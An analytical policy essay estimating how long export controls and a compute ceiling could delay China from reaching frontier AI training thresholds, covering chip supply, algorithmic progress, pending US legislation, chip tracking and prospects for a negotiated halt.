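A reasonable starting value for E₀ is 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what Huawei's Horinger site could perform in 100 days at 40% of its peak speed. If the threshold is 10²⁹ FLOP, chips grow 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 1.5-fold, the sum is:

ln(357) ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.5) = 5.88 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 7.9 years

Nobody knows the real threshold, so the three in the table are illustrations. The lowest, 10²⁷, is Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos Preview. Growth of 1.4-fold a year is about what Epoch AI projects for Horinger up to early 2028. Twofold growth is closer to that of China's whole stock in 2026, if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate. For methods, threefold a year is the usual middle estimate, and 1.5-fold is near the bottom of the published range.

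| Yearly growth in chips | Yearly gain from methods | Years to 10²⁷ | Years to 10²⁸ | Years to 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.4 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| None | 3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| None | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 14.5 |

Years are counted from August 2026 to the date when China could start the training run. A ceiling at 10²⁷ fails within about three years even if China never gets another chip. A ceiling at 10²⁹ could last from three to nearly fifteen years.

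### What buys the most time

The threshold matters most because we are so uncertain about it. Raising it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ multiplies every time in the table by 4.6. Each further tenfold increase adds 1.3 years in the fastest case and 5.7 years in the slowest.

The pace of research is the next factor in how long a ceiling could last. If computing power from chips grows 1.4-fold a year, slowing the yearly gain from better methods from threefold to 1.5-fold almost doubles the time. If computing power doesn't grow at all, the same slowdown multiplies the time by 2.7.

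Export controls slow the growth in chips, which matters less while methods are improving quickly. If China's largest runs could grow fourfold a year, as the world's largest have done, and methods improved threefold, China would reach 10²⁹ in 2.4 years. Controls that cut the growth in chips to twofold a year would delay this by 11 months, and an embargo that stopped that growth would delay it by three years. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the same embargo would cause a delay of about 11 years. Chip controls are therefore much more valuable if something else is holding back research.

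### Where forecasts would put the threshold

Forecasts of when American companies will automate AI research give a rough idea of how much compute that might take. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for an AI that fully replaces human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). By November, everyone who worked on the group's latest update thought AI that could replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

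SpaceX's Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If the largest American runs grow fivefold a year from there and methods become three times as efficient each year, a run in late 2027 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and one at the end of 2028 to about 10³⁰. If the forecasts are right, the threshold for automated research is probably no higher than 10³⁰ FLOP, and it could be much lower.

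These forecasts therefore point to the right-hand column of the table or a little beyond it. China would reach 10³⁰ in 4.6 years in the fastest case and 20 years in the slowest. That is the most favourable reading for a ceiling, and it applies only to people whose main fear is automated research. The left-hand column applies to people who would draw the line at Mythos-level hacking.

### Pooling chips, and forecasts of China's supply

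Starting from one site probably makes the ceiling look stronger than it is. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's AI computing power and gathers most of it, 10% of the world total, into a single national project. A tenth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million, about Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips in China at the time. Together they could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 25 times as much as Horinger.

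If China could train on all its chips at once, it would already be past 10²⁷, and it would reach 10²⁸ within a year even with no new chips and slow research. Reaching 10²⁹ would take between 1.5 and 6.6 years. Perfect pooling is unrealistic, but a government that tried hard would probably fall between the two starting points. In *Why America Wins*, China begins to concentrate its chips in 2026, and the Horinger campus is a step in that direction. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings.

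Errors in the other direction are smaller. At the lowest utilization that Denain and Wu assumed, Horinger would perform only 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Starting from that figure would add about seven months in the fastest case and two and a half years in the slowest.

As another check, Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for 2030 has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which could perform about 4 to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days if China pooled them. After four years of improvement in methods at the slower rate, that would be equivalent to 2 to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, well above the highest threshold in the table. If China could pool only a tenth of the chips, it would pass 10²⁸ but not 10²⁹. If methods improved threefold a year, a tenth of the chips would be more than enough to pass 10²⁹.

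Even in the pessimistic forecast, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese memory, which is 12 times Horinger's present capacity. The twofold growth in the table would give only a fivefold increase by the end of 2028, so chip supply alone doesn't rule out the faster rows. Growth would fall short of those rows only if China concentrated its chips poorly or chose to use them for other things.

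The AI Futures Project's assumptions about China's supply look too high. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which borrows from them, the group assumes China will have 11% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 and almost 16% by the end of the decade. Nvidia alone may make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so 16% of the world's total would be at least 16 million. China could have that many by 2030 only if something like Epoch AI's optimistic case came true or if China imported a great many chips.

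Chinese lithography hardly affects these results. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese DUV machines around 2035, and EUV later still. By then China would have crossed 10²⁹ in every row of the table except the last.

### Worn-out chips and longer training runs

MIRI expects a country outside its coalition to lose computing power over time, because chips break down and become obsolete. Obsolescence matters less for reaching a fixed threshold than for keeping up in a race, because the threshold doesn't rise when better chips come out. According to IFP, AI chips have been used to train leading models for roughly four years, but developers retire them mainly because better ones are available. An H100 that still works in 2036 will do as many operations a second as it did in 2022.

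Chip failures would delay China, but by much less if research is fast. If a tenth of China's chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, the time to reach 10²⁹ would rise from 14.5 years to 19.6 with slow research, but only from 5.4 to 5.9 with fast research. To hold the ceiling forever, a third of the surviving chips would have to fail every year with slow research, or two-thirds with fast research. China can also replace failed chips. Its production in 2026, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, is more than half of all the AI computing power it had at the end of 2025.

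A patient developer could partly make up for a lack of chips by training for longer than 100 days. If a run uses the chips and methods available when it starts, the length that gets the result soonest is

best length in years = 1 ÷ (ln c + ln m)

That is about seven months in the fastest row of the table and two and a half years in the slowest. In the slowest case, China could start a 10²⁹ run after nine years and finish it after eleven and a half, about three years sooner than if it waited until it could complete the run in 100 days. Keeping a run going for that long would be very difficult in practice, but doing so would shorten the ceiling most in the cases where it would otherwise last longest.

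### Whether research would slow down too

The formula treats chips and methods as independent. If researchers need growing amounts of computing power to find better methods, an embargo would slow progress on both, and the ceiling would last much longer.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a model on that assumption. It measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of task length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that, at recent rates, each tenfold increase in physical compute has come with a 5.4-fold improvement in methods. If that ratio held inside China and its physical compute grew 1.4-fold a year, its methods would improve by about 28% a year. China would then need ten years to reach 10²⁹, rather than the four in the table. If its physical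 compute did not grow at all, research would eventually stall and the ceiling might last indefinitely.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), however, concludes from past discoveries that export controls are unlikely to slow research in rival countries. The paper lists 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power needed to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations.

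Barnett's figures are too low, since they come from published successes and leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at full scale. The compute needed is also rising. On current trends, a typical improvement in 2028 will require about 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. But Horinger alone could run 80 projects of that size at once today, so even if the figures are far too low, China could still do a lot of research. A complete embargo would probably slow Chinese research somewhat by ruling out the biggest tests, but I see little reason to expect the research to stop.

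A halt in American frontier progress would slow China in a different way, by leaving it less to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows, but the second source runs out as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, a figure Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. To produce that figure, 81% of the follower's progress must come from the leader at the start, a share Gan calculated rather than measured. If the share is anywhere near right, Chinese progress would drop sharply once there was nothing left to absorb. Kokotajlo similarly thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress.

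A single discovery could also speed China up by years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed 7.2-fold. Another discovery like that would take almost five years off the slowest row of the table, and it might come without warning. AI that helps with research could have a larger effect. If it doubled the pace at which methods improve, the times for 10²⁹ with no new chips would halve, to 7.3 and 2.7 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that growth in physical computing power will hit limits within a decade, but that progress in methods could accelerate dramatically.

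### How long a halt would have to last

Most people who want a halt want it to last longer than the periods in the table. Scher and colleagues describe one lasting "potentially decades". They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control.

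Kokotajlo is not sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that the work would take a few years with help from a huge number of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause at the level of top human experts for the last five of those years, so they have AI researchers to help. A halt meant to stop short of automated research would not provide that help, so by Kokotajlo's estimate it would probably have to last more than ten years.

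The formula also works backwards. For a ceiling to last a given number of years, China's chips and methods together must grow no faster than this:

| Length of halt | Most growth a year, 10²⁷ | Most growth a year, 10²⁸ | Most growth a year, 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29% | 104% | 224% |
| 10 years | 14% | 43% | 80% |
| 20 years | 7% | 20% | 34% |
| 30 years | 4% | 13% | 22% |

The lowest estimate of progress in methods is 60% a year, from the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment. At that rate, a ten-year ceiling at 10²⁹ would hold only if China's chips grew by no more than about 12% a year. A twenty-year ceiling would fail at any of these thresholds, even with no new chips.

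One commenter on *AI 2040* thought that heavy limits on computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, with research continuing more slowly. At a threshold of 10²⁹ and with no growth in chips, a ceiling would last that long only if methods improved by just 22% to 48% a year. Methods could improve that slowly if research depends heavily on computing power. But the commenter meant worldwide limits, which would cover the chips China already has.

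A five-year ceiling is much more plausible. It would hold at 10²⁹ if an embargo nearly stopped the growth in China's chips and methods improved no more than threefold a year. It would also hold if chips grew 1.4-fold a year and methods improved no more than about 2.3-fold a year. Amodei's view that withholding chips could delay China by no more than a few years fits the middle of the first table, though he based it on how soon China could make its own chips.

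A ceiling that lasted much longer would probably also require limits on research. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, and it rates progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse. It suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work. The states imposing export controls could do that at home, but in China they would need the government's consent.

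## Stricter controls, and controls as leverage for an agreement

Congress may soon close some of the gaps in the export controls. Three bills, on chipmaking equipment, chip tracking and chip sales, are on course to be added to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, first backed them on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to be added.

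### Equipment, parts and repairs

The MATCH Act would do the most to limit what China can make for itself. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 2 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. That version would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies in the law, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains. It also covers components, according to the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026). A strict ban on components could also slow China's efforts to build its own lithography machines, because many of their critical parts come from Japan.

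Restricting repairs may matter more than restricting sales of new machines. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts think all these tools would stop working within a year without that help. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and were hired in China, so the factories could hire them at higher pay to do the same work.

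Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, for example, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether these suppliers could keep delivering. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might fill the gap, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many tools. But ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years if ASML's machines stopped.

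The version headed for the defence bill is softer than the earlier text, which would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools. ASML would instead need American permission, so a president who wanted a trade deal could let the servicing continue. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which Washington would impose its own on their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

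The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government called its reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Dutch MPs warned that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ChinaTalk expects the alliance to survive because it has survived worse, including American threats to annex Greenland. That may be right for the next few years, but a long halt would need Dutch cooperation under many American presidents, and a government that complies only under threat may stop complying when the threat weakens.

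### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. It would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, through inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements would add little, because smugglers who already lie to suppliers would lie in the statements too.

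Signals are harder to fake, because no message travels faster than light. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The delay then sets a limit:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time until the reply arrives ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from somewhere else.

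The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

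Tracking can show that a chip has gone missing but can't recover it. Chips that stopped working when their location couldn't be verified would better protect a ceiling on China's AI capability. Neither measure would affect chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to let them transmit their location.

### Rented chips

BIS already requires a licence for chips going to data centres that serve large Chinese customers. The third bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, now also contains language on remote access, which would make the licence requirement harder for a later administration to drop. The bill would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but a ceiling on China's AI capability would need a ban with no end date.

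Chatham House would go further and restrict who can use frontier AI systems, what they can ask and how much they can use. This would help against copying as well as rental, but it would also require companies to check and monitor many innocent customers.

### Weights and research papers

Protecting the weights of American models from Chinese spies depends mostly on security inside American companies. Export law can forbid a company to send its weights to China, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing them. Practical measures include giving fewer people access, isolating the computers that hold the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the building. At a megabyte a second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days, which gives guards time to notice. Such limits slow down the company's own researchers, and the strictest one, keeping a model off every network,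 makes the model impossible to sell.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Anthropic temporarily withdrew them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the letter didn't make clear whether it covered the models themselves, their use or both.

Limits on publishing research are even further from an export control. American export rules exempt published information, so a ban on publishing would probably need a new law, and it would face a constitutional challenge. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A broad ban would also hurt safety researchers, who depend on published work. Leading American companies already keep many of their methods secret,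 so a ban would take less away from China than it would have ten years ago.

### How much time the measures might add

The formula for how long a ceiling lasts can be used to estimate the rough value of each measure. Suppose China starts with 2 million H100-equivalents, makes 1.1 million a year and smuggles in 480,000 a year. Its stock grows by 79% in the first year. The table assumes that China's largest training runs start at what Horinger can do and keep growing at that rate, and that each measure works perfectly.

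| What changes | Years to 10²⁹ FLOP if methods improve 3 times a year | Years if methods improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Smuggling ends | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Chinese chip production halves | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Chinese chip production stops | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| China learns no more methods from abroad | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Smuggling, production and learning from abroad all stop | 10.7 | 29 |

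Flawless tracking would add between four months and a year. Ending China's access to foreign methods would add more, if half of its progress comes from abroad. The measures also reinforce one another. Together they could hold a ceiling at 10²⁹ for a decade or more, but only if every Chinese chip factory stopped. No one expects that from a rule that lets ASML apply for servicing licences. The same perfect enforcement would hold a ceiling at 10²⁷ for only two to six years.

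Rental works differently because it gives China a larger stock of computing power at once. Cutting off the 670,000 H100-equivalents in King's lower estimate would delay China by two to four months. If Chinese companies had gone on to rent all 9 million that King thought possible, the delay would be one to two years, so the rental rules are mainly valuable for keeping rentals from growing. The table has no row for the security of model weights because stealing them would let China skip the wait altogether.

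### Sabotage and threats

If sanctions failed, MIRI's coalition would turn to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a related idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if any state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of this could deter everyone from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The possible attacks they list range from spying and hidden interference in training runs to strikes on data centres.

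A plan that relies on such threats no longer relies on export controls alone. It may not need a treaty, but it does need China to agree to stop, even if China agrees only because it fears attack.

Large Chinese sites are easy to find, but damaging one delays its work only until the owner repairs it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. China could rebuild faster, and it has nuclear weapons. It could also attack American data centres in return, though that threat would deter the United States much less if it had already closed its largest AI projects.

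### Whether a lead brings China to the table

Export controls might also change the chance that China agrees to a halt. Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in AI. That lead would give Washington leverage, whereas both sides would be afraid to slow down in a close race. Anthropic is mostly referring to dialogue on AI safety and governance, which would require much less of Beijing than a halt.

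Some people who want a mutual pause draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that easing the controls could make a pause easier to negotiate. China's government has built much of its national story around catching up after a century of foreign humiliation, so it is unlikely to accept a deal that leaves it permanently behind, and the limit would have to be the same for both countries. But the further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by accepting an equal limit. Controls that work well therefore make the United States less willing to agree, and they also make China more suspicious.

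Nuclear history has examples of a country that was behind both refusing and accepting limits. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to give up its weapons once an international agency controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. But in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads, the Soviets agreed to ban most nuclear tests. A large American lead doesn't rule out an agreement, but the 1963 treaty let the Soviets keep building weapons, while a halt would require China to stop building better AI.

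Recent dealings with China give little reason to ease the controls without getting something in return. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, China accepted no public limit on its AI. Tightening hasn't prevented talks either. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, two years after the first chip controls, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the remote-access rule. The United States didn't ask China to stop developing AI in any of these talks, so they can't show how China would respond.

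### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials usually describe the controls as an obstacle to cooperation. At the first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening US-China relations were harming efforts to manage AI's risks. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for global cooperation on AI and complained of a chip shortage in the same speech.

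Beijing's response to the three bills in Congress was harsher. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Liu appealed to free trade and stable supply chains, but he didn't offer to limit Chinese AI in exchange for chips. The other three statements included no such offer either.

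These officials want the controls lifted, so they have reason to exaggerate the harm to cooperation. But Beijing does treat American control over chips as a threat in itself. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security flaws, and cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking. A treaty that required chips to report their location would have to overcome the same suspicion, perhaps by having the chips report to a joint agency.

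### What the controls are worth in a bargain

Chatham House doubts that chips give Washington much bargaining power, because an adversary will find a way around any single point of control. It cites DeepSeek's efficient models and the phone that Huawei launched in 2023 despite American restrictions. It recommends adding more layers of control, including thresholds for training compute and checks on cloud customers, because it thinks evading them all at once is much harder.

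A leaky control can still be useful in a negotiation. Chinese AI executives say the chip shortage is their main constraint, so an offer to end it would have value. That value will shrink as Huawei makes more chips and methods improve, which is a reason to make the offer early. The US would also have to persuade China that it would keep its side of the deal, which is difficult after the US reversals on Nvidia's sales.

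ChinaTalk points out that if Congress wrote the controls into law, a president could tell Beijing that he had no power to lift them, so China would gain nothing by demanding chipmaking tools. But he also couldn't offer to lift the controls in exchange for a halt.

ChinaTalk draws a comparison with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union. In its view, the amendment caused little backlash because it came from Congress. That seems to understate the backlash. Moscow cancelled a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975, and the number of Jews it allowed to leave, which the amendment was meant to increase, fell that year. But the amendment did specify what Moscow had to do to get better terms. Congress could do the same for AI by promising access to chips if China accepted inspections and a limit on training. The present bills have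 a different purpose. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, presents the MATCH Act as a way to keep adversaries from buying tools they can't build themselves.

### If China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think negotiation is a trap. They say China wants arms control for AI because American courts would force American companies to comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't. As a fast follower, China would also benefit if the United States slowed down. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on Cold War agreements. They also argue that inspectors couldn't verify a treaty, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They think the only policy that could work is to deny China chips, tools, cloud access, software and talent, whether it agrees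 or not.

Of the four views, this is the closest to the claim that China's consent is unnecessary, but Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and use denial to protect its lead. They put the "half-life" of the chokepoints at five to ten years, in a part of the article that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. They cite four works for that range but don't say which one it came from or exactly what would halve. Taken at face value, this estimate would mean that denial weakens substantially within a decade, well before a long halt would end.

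Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is strongest against rules on how people use AI. Limits on training are easier to check because the largest training runs need big data centres. The historical record is also more mixed than they suggest. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors checked, although the United States later accused Russia of breaking the same treaty. And as Dodge and Hochberg say, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. An embargo could punish cheating with far less danger than war, provided the states imposing export controls had kept the ability to impose one.

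Export controls would also make an agreement easier to verify. Secret training runs would be much easier for inspectors to find if few foreign chips had gone missing, and tracking would help account for the rest. Huawei's chips would be harder to account for, because China has no reason to build in a tracker that reports to Washington. Inspectors would probably have to count those chips as they leave the factory, which would require Beijing's permission.
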